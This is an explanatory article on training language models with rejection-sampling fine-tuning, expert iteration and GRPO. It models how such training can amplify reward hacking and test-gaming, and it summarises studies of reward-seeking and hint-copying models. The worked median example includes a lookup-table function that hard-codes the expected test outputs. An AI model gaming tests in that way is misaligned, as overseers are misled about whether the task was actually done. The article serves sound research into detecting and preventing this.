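# Training language models on samples that pass a check, and whether it teaches them to game tests

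## How passing attempts become training data

A language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It generates an answer by drawing tokens one after another from those probabilities, and drawing again usually produces a different answer. Developers first train a model on a very large collection of text, mostly written by people. They then train it further on narrower material to improve it at skills such as mathematics or programming.

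Models now generate much of that narrower material themselves. A developer sets a task, the model attempts it several times, a program marks each attempt as passed or failed, and the passing attempts become training examples. The main appeal is that nobody has to write solutions by hand. The weakness is that the program tests only what its author thought to test, so an attempt may pass through luck or a trick without doing the task, and training on it makes similar attempts more likely. Researchers have tested whether this turns an occasional bad pass into a habit, whether the habit grows when the cycle repeats, and whether it carries over to other tasks, but their results do not all agree.

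### A task with three tests

Take a small programming task. The model must write a Python function called `median` that sorts a list of numbers and returns the middle value, or the average of the two middle values when the list has an even number of entries. The developer has written three tests:

```python
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([5]) == 5
assert median([9, 4, 7, 1, 8]) == 7
```

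Here the tests are the *checker*, the program or model that marks an attempt as passed or failed. For a maths problem, the checker might only compare the last number in the answer with the known result.

A *retry loop* samples attempts from the model until one passes the checker, then keeps that one. The first attempt returns the middle entry of the list without sorting, which gives 1 on the first test, so it fails. The second attempt returns the mean. The mean of 3, 1 and 2 is 2, and the mean of 5 is 5, so it passes two tests, but it fails the last one because it gives 5.8. The third attempt sorts the list and returns the middle entry. It passes all three tests, so the loop stops and returns the program to whoever asked for the function.

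The loop so far has not changed the model, which is as likely as before to omit the sorting if the loop is run again. The model changes if the developer stores the accepted program with the task description, collects thousands of such pairs, and runs *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) on them. SFT is further training that makes a model more likely to produce given example outputs. The stored pair contains only the task description and the program that passed, not the two failed attempts before it.

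### Three programs that pass

The accepted program is wrong.

```python
def median(xs):                 # the odd-length program
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

On the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3, where the median is 2.5. All three tests happen to use lists of odd length, so none of them exposes the mistake. An attempt like this, which passes the checker although it does not do the task, is a *false positive*. A correct program needs one more case:

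```python
def median(xs):                 # the correct program
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return s[n // 2]
    return (s[n // 2 - 1] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

And there is a quite different way to get through:

```python
def median(xs):                 # the lookup table
    known = {(3, 1, 2): 2, (5,): 5, (9, 4, 7, 1, 8): 7}
    return known.get(tuple(xs), 0)
```

The lookup table holds the three expected answers and returns 0 for every other list.

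The developer would like to train on the *true reward*, the score an attempt would get from someone judging it by what the designer wanted, but has only the *proxy reward*, the score the checker gives. All three programs earn a proxy reward of 1. If the designer judges all-or-nothing, the correct program earns a true reward of 1, while the odd-length program and the lookup table earn 0. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), calls the true reward minus the proxy reward the proxy gap. Here the gap is 0 for the correct program and −1 for the other two.

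*Reward hacking* means getting a high proxy reward but a low true reward by a route the designer did not intend. The lookup table is a clear case. It is also *test-gaming*, a term that covers hard-coding expected outputs and altering the test file, because it targets the tests. The odd-length program is an ordinary bug that the tests missed. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) similarly treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, in which the model actively exploits a weakness instead of merely benefiting from inadequate tests. The distinction can be hard to apply, because the odd-length program's code doesn't show whether the model omitted the even case by accident or because no test called for it.

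The training algorithm receives only the checker's result, which is the same for all three programs, so it does not distinguish between them.

A model's *disposition* is its tendency to do something on a single attempt, with no retry loop around it. If the model writes the lookup table in two of every hundred single attempts, that 2 per cent measures its disposition. A retry loop can make a system give its users lookup tables far more often than that without any change in the model. An experiment meant to show that training has taught a model to game tests therefore has to measure single attempts without the loop.

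### What the loop returns

How much the loop adds is a matter of simple probability. Write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model produces attempt $y$ when given task $x$, and let $V(x,y)$ be 1 if the attempt passes the checker and 0 if it fails. A single attempt then passes with probability $p=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)V(x,y)$. For the loop to return a particular program $y$ on attempt $k$, the first $k-1$ attempts must all fail and attempt $k$ must be $y$, and $y$ must pass. If the attempts are independent, the loop has no limit and $p$ is above zero, adding up over $k$ gives

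$$\Pr(\text{loop returns } y)=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-p)^{k-1}\,\pi(y\mid x)\,V(x,y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,V(x,y)}{p}.$$

The right-hand side is the model's own distribution conditioned on passing, so the first attempt that passes is an exact draw from that distribution. Sampling a hundred attempts and picking one of the passing ones at random would give the same distribution.

Suppose that on a single attempt the model writes the correct program 20 per cent of the time, the odd-length program 10 per cent and the lookup table 2 per cent, and fails otherwise. Then $p$ is 0.32, and the loop returns the correct program about 63 per cent of the time, the odd-length program 31 per cent and the lookup table 6 per cent. The loop multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, $1/p$, or about 3.1, so the ratio of lookup tables to correct programs is still one to ten.

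A cap on the number of attempts changes the mix of tasks in the training data. With a cap of $K$ attempts, a task yields a training example with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt passes. With a cap of ten, this probability is 98 per cent for the median task and under 10 per cent for a task on which one attempt in a hundred passes. The cap does not change the mix of passing solutions within a task, as long as the attempts are independent and the developer discards runs that never pass. The cap matters most where no honest attempt can pass, because the task is too hard for the model or the tests contain an error. If one attempt in a hundred at such a task passes by using a lookup table, an uncapped loop always returns a lookup table, while a loop capped at ten attempts usually returns nothing.

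Many developers draw a fixed number of attempts per task and keep every pass, rather than using either kind of loop. As a result, easy tasks are overrepresented in the data. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, drew 192 attempts at each of 100 counting puzzles, 34 of which were hard for the model. Only 595 of the 7,961 solutions that survived came from the hard puzzles, and five puzzles had none.

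The equivalence holds even less well when the model gets feedback between attempts. If it reads the error message from one failure before trying again, the attempts are no longer independent, and the one that passes comes from the model's distribution given both the task and the history of failures. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, model such loops and let each proposal depend in any way on earlier ones. They warn that a checker which is reliable on isolated attempts can accumulate false acceptances when a generator searches against it repeatedly. In the median task, a message that the function returned 1 where the test expected 2 reveals an expected answer, which makes a lookup table easier to write. If a developer then trains on the task and the final program without the messages, the model learns to produce on its first attempt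 a program it might almost never have produced without the feedback.

### Training on what it returns

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, to make the stored programs more probable. In symbols it minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the set of stored pairs and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the program. The sum is the log-probability of the whole program. When the programs come from the retry loop, they follow the conditioned distribution above; call it $q$. The loss then equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to $\pi_\theta$, a measure of how far apart two distributions are that reaches zero only when they match. So the loss is lowest when the model's single attempts have the distribution of the loop's output.

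In this sense, training moves a model towards what the loop would have returned. With the invented numbers, a perfect fit would make the model more likely both to write a correct program (from 20 per cent to 63) and to game the test with a lookup table (from 2 per cent to 6).

Real training falls well short of a perfect fit, particularly on new tasks. The model Chaudhry used, Qwen3-4B-Base, got 42.5 per cent of single sampled attempts right on 300 test puzzles. Given 64 attempts at each of the first 100 puzzles, it solved 98 per cent of them. Fine-tuning on passing attempts raised the single-attempt figure only to between 51 and 54 per cent. Some of that gain may come from tidier formatting, since a control model rewarded only for stating an answer clearly reached 60 per cent.

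### One family of training methods

The simplest form of the procedure described so far is *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, which samples many attempts, discards those that fail the checker, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. *Expert iteration* repeats this cycle, starting each round from the newly trained model. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) looks different because it has no stored set of good examples. A program checks each attempt, and the training algorithm uses the result as a reward to raise or lower that attempt's probability.

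The three are closer than their names suggest. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes a range of methods as one update, in which each attempt pushes the parameters in the direction that makes it more probable, multiplied by a weight:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal J=\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t w(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the weight $w$ is just $V(x,y)$, so a pass counts 1 and a failure counts 0. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove the link to reinforcement learning in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*. REINFORCE, an early and simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, multiplies each attempt's contribution to the update by its reward. If the reward is 0 or 1, the failures drop out, and the update is the same as fine-tuning on the passes, scaled by the fraction of attempts that passed. The match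 is exact when the attempts come from the current model, but older attempts need reweighting.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RLVR algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, uses the failures as well. For each task it samples a group of $G$ attempts, scores them $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and gives attempt $i$ the weight

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

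called its advantage. (The full objective also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and in the original version adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model.) Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the median task and three pass: one correct program, one odd-length program and one lookup table. Each of the three gets a weight of about +1.29, and each of the five failures about −0.77. If the lookup table had been the only pass in the group, its weight would have been +2.65. Rare passes get the strongest push, then, and on a task that the model can hardly ever solve honestly, a rare pass is more likely than usual to be a false one. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. A model that has come to pass a task every time, by whatever mixture of honest work and lookup tables, gets no further correction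 from that task.

| Method | Model that makes the attempts | Weight on a pass | Weight on a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The starting model, once | 1 | 0 (discarded) |
| Expert iteration | The latest model, once per round | 1 | 0 (discarded) |
| GRPO | The current model, at every step | Positive, larger when passes are rare | Negative |

Chaudhry measured how much these differences matter for ordinary performance, using the same checker throughout. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the 73 puzzles that the base model sometimes solved barely changed accuracy on new puzzles (66.9 per cent, against 67.3 before, with the model always choosing its most probable next token). Three rounds of the iterated version reached 70.1 per cent, and GRPO reached 77.8. These figures come from one kind of puzzle and one small model, and they don't show whether the model learned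 to game the check, because the checker compared integers exactly. They do suggest that a given checker influences a model more through GRPO than through a single round of filtering, and presumably the same is true of the checker's mistakes.

### From board games to current models

Expert iteration began with games. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a neural network to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The network, called the "apprentice", played against itself to produce positions. A slow tree search, called the "expert", simulated thousands of continuations from each position to find a better move than the network's first guess. The network then learned to imitate the search, the improved network guided the next search, and the cycle repeated. The final program, which started with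 no knowledge of the game, beat MoHex 1.0, a former Olympiad champion. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, works on the same principle, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains.

In the language-model version, the retry loop replaces the tree search as the slow procedure that gets better results than a single guess. In Hex, the proxy reward and the true reward coincide because a chain of stones from one side to the other is a win. With three unit tests, the two rewards may differ, since code can pass all three and still be wrong.

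Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named rejection-sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled 100 solutions to each training question in GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems, removed those with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation, and fine-tuned the original model on the rest together with the human solutions. The accuracy of LLaMA-7B, a small open model, rose from 35.9 per cent with human solutions alone to 41.7 per cent with its own samples added, and to 49.3 per cent with solutions pooled from several models. The larger LLaMA-33B did not gain from its own samples. Before training, they also kept only one solution for each distinct list of equations, which cut LLaMA-7B's correct solutions from 53 per question to about 5. Training on this reduced set is no longer equivalent to conditioning on a pass,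 because a route that turned up once counts as much as one that turned up forty times. This gives an unusual trick more weight relative to the common honest method.

Later that year, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran the cycle repeatedly on Google's PaLM 2 models under the name ReST-EM, and showed that several earlier methods, including STaR, follow the same two steps of sampling and refitting. They drew 32 attempts at each of 7,500 competition maths problems and 64 at each of 2,342 introductory programming problems, and kept at most ten passing solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. Each round sampled from the latest model but fine-tuned the original one afresh, a variation on expert iteration that transferred better to other programming problems. In maths, the largest model's test accuracy was 41 per cent after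 two rounds and 41.9 after three. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second lowered test performance even though performance on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting to a small set of problems. The next section covers how repetition affects the share of gamed solutions.

The cycle can also run without a developer setting it up. Corrêa and colleagues point out that people tend to publish the model outputs that worked for them and the next model trains on those outputs, so users' choices act as a checker that nobody designed. They simulated this over five generations with planning puzzles and an exact plan checker, and the number of solved puzzles more than doubled in each of three domains. When a puzzle had several valid plans, they kept the shortest. In the median task, a preference for short solutions would favour the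 odd-length program over the correct one.

By 2026 these methods are routine, and developers often use several of them in one model. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the developers of this large open-weight model from China used reinforcement learning and rejection sampling to improve its fine-tuning data for coding. When a kept attempt contained errors, they left the erroneous parts in the training text but excluded them from the loss, so that the model would learn to recover from errors without learning to make them. They then used GRPO-based training on mathematics, science and code, with groups of 32 attempts and pass-or-fail rewards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specialist models that were fine-tuned and then trained with GRPO, using rule-based checkers or test cases wherever a task was easy to verify.

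Developers have good reason to filter training samples. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), fine-tuning an earlier GLM model on 1,181 samples without rejection sampling lowered its average score over five benchmarks from 0.405 to 0.205. Fine-tuning on the same number of samples with rejection sampling raised the score from 0.405 to 0.421.

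## A worked model of how test-gaming grows or shrinks over rounds

Filtering improves a model when passing attempts are better, on the whole, than failing ones. The filter also keeps any gamed attempt that passes. Whether gaming makes up a larger or smaller share of the next model's output depends mostly on one ratio.

### The odds rule

Each of a model's attempts is either gaming or honest. A gaming attempt is meant to pass the tests, like the lookup table, while an honest attempt is meant to do the task and may well fail. The odd-length program counts as honest here, so the rule below covers gaming, not all false positives. The share of gaming attempts is $g$, and the probability of passing the checker is $a$ for a gaming attempt and $b$ for an honest one.

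The model makes one attempt at each of many tasks. A fraction $ga$ of all its attempts are gaming attempts that pass, and a fraction $(1-g)b$ are honest attempts that pass. If the next model imitates the accepted set perfectly, its own share of gaming is

$$g'=\frac{ga}{ga+(1-g)b},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{g'}{1-g'}=\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{g}{1-g}.$$

The odds of gaming are $g/(1-g)$. Each round of selection and imitation multiplies these odds by $a/b$, so $n$ rounds multiply them by $(a/b)^n$ if the pass rates $a$ and $b$ stay constant.

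A model that games the test in 1 per cent of its attempts has odds of gaming of 1 to 99. If its gaming attempts always pass and its honest attempts pass one time in five, $a/b$ is 5, and each round multiplies the odds by 5. Over four rounds they rise to 5 to 99, 25 to 99, 125 to 99 and 625 to 99, or about 5, 20, 56 and 86 per cent of all attempts. The table compares this case with three others that also start at 1 per cent.

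| After round | $a=1$, $b=0.2$ | $a=1$, $b$ rising: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | $a=b$ | $a=0.1$, $b=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 1% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 11.2% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 17.4% | 1% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 86.3% | 20.8% | 1% | 0.06% |

Growth slows as honest skill rises, because the ratio shrinks towards 1. Once honest work always passes, the ratio is exactly 1 and the share of gaming stays where it is. The rule also gives a flat share whenever the checker passes both sorts of attempt equally often (the false-positive rate stayed flat in an experiment on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems). Gaming declines only if the checker rejects gamed attempts more often than honest ones. Hidden tests that caught nine lookup tables in ten would give $a=0.1$, the case in the last column.

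Starting with less gaming delays its growth only modestly. At a ratio of 5, a model that starts at 1 per cent passes 50 per cent after about 2.9 rounds. Starting at 0.1 per cent delays this to about 4.3 rounds, and each further tenfold cut adds about 1.4 rounds. Under the rule, only a start at exactly zero is safe, because multiplying zero odds by any ratio leaves them at zero.

The climb to 86 per cent under "perfect imitation" assumes that the developer brings new tasks each round, that the model learns from its training data whether to game or work honestly, and that its honest attempts at the new tasks still pass only one time in five. If the new model instead copied the accepted programs themselves and met the same tasks again, every attempt in the second round would pass. Then $a$ and $b$ would both be 1, and gaming would stop rising at 4.8 per cent.

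### What retrying adds

When attempts are independent, retrying changes only how much each task contributes to the training data, but that alone can raise the share of training samples that game the tests.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 easy tasks, where honest attempts pass 90 per cent of the time, and 10,000 hard ones, where they pass 1 per cent of the time. The model games the test in 1 per cent of its attempts on both kinds of task, and those attempts always pass. With one attempt per task, the easy tasks yield 100 gamed passes and 8,910 honest ones, and the hard tasks yield 100 gamed passes and 99 honest ones. So 200 of the 9,209 accepted samples are gamed, or about 2 per cent.

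If the loop instead retries each task until a sample passes, the easy half supplies 10,000 samples, of which 1.1 per cent are gamed. The hard half, which supplied only 199 samples before, now also supplies 10,000, and just over half of those are gamed. The overall gamed share rises to about 26 per cent, with the same model and checker, because the loop now makes about fifty attempts on average at each hard task, where the first sample to pass is nearly as likely to be gamed as honest.

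Capping the number of attempts per task limits the gamed share, which is 8.7 per cent with a cap of ten and 24 per cent with a cap of a hundred. The calculation also implies that accepted samples are more often bad when they took many attempts. A human audit of false positives by number of attempts could test this directly.

The effect of a second round depends on whether the model can tell hard tasks from easy ones. If it cannot, and learns to game 26 per cent of all tasks in the first round, a second round with unlimited attempts raises gaming to about 62 per cent, compared with under 5 per cent after two rounds with single attempts. If it can, gaming rises to about 99 per cent on the hard tasks but barely changes on the easy ones, so an evaluation made up of easy tasks would miss it almost entirely.

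Both calculations are illustrations with invented numbers. They rest on these assumptions:

- Every attempt is plainly gaming or plainly honest, and a fixed pass rate describes each sort on each kind of task.
- Attempts are independent, with no error messages passed from one to the next.
- The new model reproduces the shares in its training data exactly, and carries them over to new tasks.
- The samples are so numerous that chance plays no part.
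- In the retry example, the model is no more tempted to game a hard task than an easy one.

Some of these assumptions make the results too pessimistic. Fine-tuning moves a real model only part of the way towards its training data, as happened with accuracy on Chaudhry's puzzles, and a rare habit can disappear by chance in a small run. If the model games 1 per cent of its attempts, the probability of seeing no gaming in a hundred attempts is 37 per cent. The last assumption makes the results too optimistic. If the model gamed 2 per cent of its attempts at hard tasks and none at easy ones, its average would still be 1 per cent, but retrying would give an accepted set with 34 per cent gaming.

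### The Price equation

The odds rule handles one trait with two values and one way of training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general version. Let $s_t(x,y)$ score how much of some trait the output $y$ to task $x$ has, and let $T_t$ be the average score over the model's outputs at training step $t$. Let $\omega_t(x,y)$ be the factor by which the update changes the probability of that pair, so that 2 means twice as likely as before. The new probabilities must sum to one, and therefore $\omega_t$ averages to 1 over the old distribution. The average trait after the update is the old distribution's average of $\omega_t s_{t+1}$. Subtracting $T_t$, and writing $\Delta s_t$ for $s_{t+1}-s_t$, gives

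$$T_{t+1}-T_t=\mathbb E_t[\omega_t s_{t+1}]-\mathbb E_t[s_t]=\operatorname{Cov}_t(\omega_t,s_t)+\mathbb E_t[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t].$$

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection shifts a population's average traits over generations. The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when the outputs that gain probability have more of the trait. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the score of the same output. It is zero for any trait a reader can judge from the text, such as whether a program is a lookup table, because the text is the same whichever version of the model wrote it. Transmission matters for traits that researchers measure inside the network, where an update can change how the model represents the same text.

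The odds rule drops out as a special case. Treat the choice of strategy as the thing that training reweights, and set $s=1$ for gaming and $s=0$ for honest work. Gaming then has $\omega=a/\bar p$ and honest work $\omega=b/\bar p$, where $\bar p=ga+(1-g)b$ is the overall pass rate, and the covariance comes to

$$g'-g=\frac{g(1-g)(a-b)}{\bar p}.$$

With the earlier numbers, the increase is $0.01\times0.99\times0.8/0.208$, or 3.8 percentage points, which raises the share of gamed attempts from 1 per cent to 4.8 per cent. Growth is fastest in the middle rounds because the product $g(1-g)$ is small when nearly all attempts are honest or nearly all are gamed.

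The equation is a mathematical identity, so no experiment could refute it. It requires only that training give no probability to outputs that had none before. Because it is so general, it predicts little by itself, and nobody can compute $\omega_t$ until the update has happened. Soubki and colleagues therefore call it an accounting mechanism and leave forecasting to future work.

They are mainly interested in what they call *trait hitchhiking*, where training raises or lowers a trait that the reward does not target, because the trait happens to correlate with rewarded outputs. For example, if passing programs tend to have fewer comments, the model will learn to write fewer comments. They distinguish this from reward hacking, in which the unwanted behaviour itself earns the reward. The equation covers both, but hitchhiking can happen even when the checker has no flaws.

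### Simulated learners

Soubki and colleagues first tried the equation on a policy small enough to enumerate, with 512 prompts, 16 possible actions per prompt, and a stored probability for each action. Each action had a hidden quality that set its chance of reward, and a fixed yes-or-no trait that the reward ignored. They ran 2,000 GRPO updates and varied the correlation between the trait and quality. With the reward unchanged, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. When no action had the trait, training could not make it more common.

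*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) simulated faulty checking with deliberately buggy checkers for arithmetic answers, tool calls in JSON and short Python functions, each paired with a strict version. The buggy arithmetic checker accepted the first number anywhere in a response, and the buggy code checker ran only the visible tests and took printed text as evidence of a correct result. The buggy checkers passed 83 per cent of generated wrong answers in arithmetic, 87 per cent for tool calls and 56 per cent for code, while the strict versions passed none.

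Ray then let two simple optimizers loose on the arithmetic and tool-call checkers. One was a search that kept high-scoring answer templates and mutated them. The other was a policy gradient (the family of methods to which REINFORCE belongs) that adjusted one number per template. Neither could see the checker's code. These are the final-round averages over ten runs:

| Optimizer and task | Buggy checker: reward | Buggy checker: correct by strict standard | Strict checker: reward and correctness |
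|---|---|---|---|
| Template search, arithmetic | 0.967 | 0.154 | 0.762 |
| Template search, tool calls | 1.000 | 0.150 | 0.792 |
| Policy gradient, arithmetic | 0.972 | 0.169 | 0.906 |
| Policy gradient, tool calls | 1.000 | 0.178 | 0.916 |

Correct answers did not disappear under the buggy checkers, presumably because they passed too. This resembles the case $a=b$, in which selection removes the answers that fail without favoring any of those that pass. In the runs with a strict checker, $a$ was zero and false answers received no reward.

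Exploits were also easy to find. Under the buggy arithmetic checker, random queries from the template pool found one within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. But Ray had put the exploits in the pool himself and trained no neural network, so the simulation does not show how often a language model would produce them unprompted. His more practical result is that repairing the checkers eliminated their false positives on the cases he tested. Requiring a marked final answer cut the arithmetic checker's false positives from 83 to 23 per cent, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest. For code, refusing printed output as evidence and then adding hidden tests cut the rate from 55 per cent to zero on the same cases. In the odds rule, each repair lowers $a$.

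In both of these simulations the starting mix was mostly a given. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from an AI safety research group, makes it the subject, and finds that policy gradients depart from the odds rule in an important way. Let the model choose among a few behaviours with probabilities $\pi_i$, each set by its own adjustable parameter, and let behaviour $i$ earn reward $r_i$ on average. The gradient moves parameter $i$ in proportion to $\pi_i(r_i-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the current average reward. The factor $\pi_i$ is there because the model can only learn from behaviours it samples. For two behaviours with the same reward $r$, it follows that

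$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=(\pi_1-\pi_2)(r-\bar r).$$

The more common of the two passing behaviours grows at the expense of the other as long as the model sometimes fails. Under the odds rule, their ratio would stay the same. The difference comes from the step size. Fitting a filtered data set perfectly multiplies the probability of every passing behaviour by the same factor, while a small gradient step moves common behaviours further than rare ones.

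Geodesic then gives honest work an average reward of 0.8 and hacking a reward of 1. Suppose the model starts with 1 per cent hacking, 30 per cent honest work and 69 per cent failure. The average reward is 0.25, so the push on hacking is $0.01\times0.75=0.0075$, while the push on honest work is $0.30\times0.55=0.165$, over twenty times as large. Honest work therefore grows much faster at first, even though hacking has the higher reward. As honest work takes over, however, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the advantage of honest work disappears, while hacking keeps an advantage of 0.2. Given enough steps, training with the exact gradient always ends at the behaviour with the highest reward. Starting with much more honest work than hacking delays the shift to hacking in this model, and a developer who stops early may never see it.

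Real training follows a noisy estimate of that gradient from a handful of samples. In Geodesic's simulations, this noise makes runs from the same starting point end in different places depending on the first few batches. A run that starts from a point that is safe under the exact gradient can still sample the hack early and lock it in. Geodesic used a relative of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. It expects GRPO to behave similarly, although that division gives extra weight to rare passes and so might favour a rare hack somewhat more.

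### Measurements on language models

Soubki and colleagues also ran an experiment with an actual language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which is very small by current standards. They gave it arithmetic questions with four options, such as $(36+22)\times6$, and a hint like "My guess is B." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time in separate runs, and a control had no hints. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question. They repeated every condition three times.

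Each model answered 512 fixed test questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. The hint effect is how much more often the model chose a given wrong option when the hint named that option than when it named the other wrong option. The effect is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them. After training with hints that were right at least half the time, the models followed nearly every wrong hint. The effect stayed near 0 when training hints were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, and when training included no hints. The cumulative Price estimate matched the measured change to within 0.033 in every condition.

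The odds rule may explain why the break falls where it does. Copying the hint passes as often as the hint is right, so $a$ is the hint's accuracy, and $b$ is the model's accuracy when it relies on itself. Responses were limited to 16 tokens, which left almost no room for working. If the model was mostly guessing among four options, $b$ was about 0.25. Copying would then pass about as often as guessing when the hint is right 25 per cent of the time, and about twice as often when it is right 50 per cent of the time. This explanation fits all the conditions, but it is an inference, because the experiment did not set out to measure $b$.

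The checker in this experiment rewarded only correct answers, but training still produced a model that gives wrong answers whenever someone suggests them. The model learned a shortcut that worked well enough on the training questions. This failure differs from gaming a faulty test, though selection strengthens both in the same way.

A further experiment tracked 15 internal features of a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, during 20 GRPO updates on the GSM8K word problems. The features were patterns of activation extracted by a separate tool, and the researchers froze the layers that computed them so that the transmission term was zero. Features that went with correct answers before training generally became more active, and those that went with wrong answers became less active. The Price estimates of each step's change correlated with the measured changes at 0.98. Most of the change happened within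 three to five updates, while accuracy on the training problems kept improving. A feature's correlation with correct answers before training therefore indicated the direction of its change but was a poor guide to the size.

The claim that gaming cannot start from zero fits neural networks less well than it fits the toy models. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes models that first learned from a corpus of games in which a familiar action, using a key, usually works, but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When the corpus contained the switch in one of every 23 decisions, reinforcement learning with small groups taught the models to switch in nine of ten runs and closed 83 per cent of the gap to the best possible policy. When the switch was rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the habit of using the key and left the models worse off than they would have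 been without it. These results agree with the toy models. But in one run, the model's probability of switching to the hammer under one of the game's rules rose by 93 percentage points even though it had never tried the hammer under that rule.

This is probably because a network uses the same parameters for many decisions, so what it learns on one rule carries over to another. A table with a separate entry for each action has no such link. Even if a developer finds no gaming on one kind of task, training may still introduce it there if the model is rewarded for gaming on other tasks.

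### Varied training

That kind of transfer may also determine which sort of gaming becomes most common. A lookup table for the median task is useless on any other task, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it could raise scores on all of them. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, explores when training would favour this general habit, which it calls reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model regularly reasons about how to get the reward and acts on that reasoning. The term is broader than test-gaming, because such a model may behave well where honest work scores best.

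In the toy model, each training environment has its own probability of reward-seeking and two success rates that improve with practice, one for when the model reasons about reward and one for when it uses task-specific methods. Practice in one environment also helps in similar ones. With a single environment, reward-seeking takes over if it works better from the start and the task-specific method improves slowly, or if the two start out equally good and reward-seeking improves much faster. Adding environments effectively speeds up the learning of any skill that transfers between them. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over, and this relation is close to a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. In simulations where the environments differed, more variety still favoured reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking gave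 an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the task-specific skills.

The result depends heavily on those provisos. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task honestly does nothing for a model that reasons about reward. A commenter points out that reward-seeking isn't the only thing that is useful across tasks, since arithmetic also transfers well. Varied training would favour general honest skills too, and the toy model cannot predict how much it would favour each.

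Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, treats the question more formally. Its method, Trait Selection Decomposition, splits the change in how often a trait appears into the contributions of different training pressures, and the researchers checked the decomposition on real training runs. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. As with the Price equation, confirming that the decomposition adds up does not confirm that prediction.

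Direct measurements of reward-seeking are still few, and they conflict. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of OpenAI's o3, from a single reinforcement-learning run, more often chose what they believed their grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Both studies compared stages of training, but the prediction is about the diversity of training tasks, which neither study varied.

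## STaR and right answers reached by wrong reasoning

The odds rule applies to any trait that changes an attempt's chance of passing, including traits unrelated to gaming. Unsound reasoning is one such trait. A model can reason badly and still reach the right answer, and a checker that compares only answers will pass that attempt. If the developer wanted sound reasoning, the attempt is a false positive. STaR, an early method for training language models on their own reasoning, already had this problem in 2022.

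### How STaR works

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted models to write out their reasoning before answering, but human-written reasoning is expensive to collect. They had thousands of questions with known answers and only a handful of worked examples. Their method, whose name is short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", gets the model to write the missing reasoning, called a *rationale*. One round goes like this:

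1. The developer puts about ten worked examples in front of each question, and the model writes a rationale and an answer.
2. If the answer matches the known one, the developer keeps the rationale.
3. If it doesn't, the developer asks again with the correct answer marked in the question, and keeps the new rationale if it ends on that answer.
4. The developer deletes the hint, so that the training text looks as if the model had found the answer unaided.
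5. The developer fine-tunes the original model on everything kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

The rounds continue until accuracy stops improving, and nobody reads the rationales. Without the hints, STaR is expert iteration with one attempt per question, and it stalls once the model stops solving new questions, because failed attempts add nothing to the training data.

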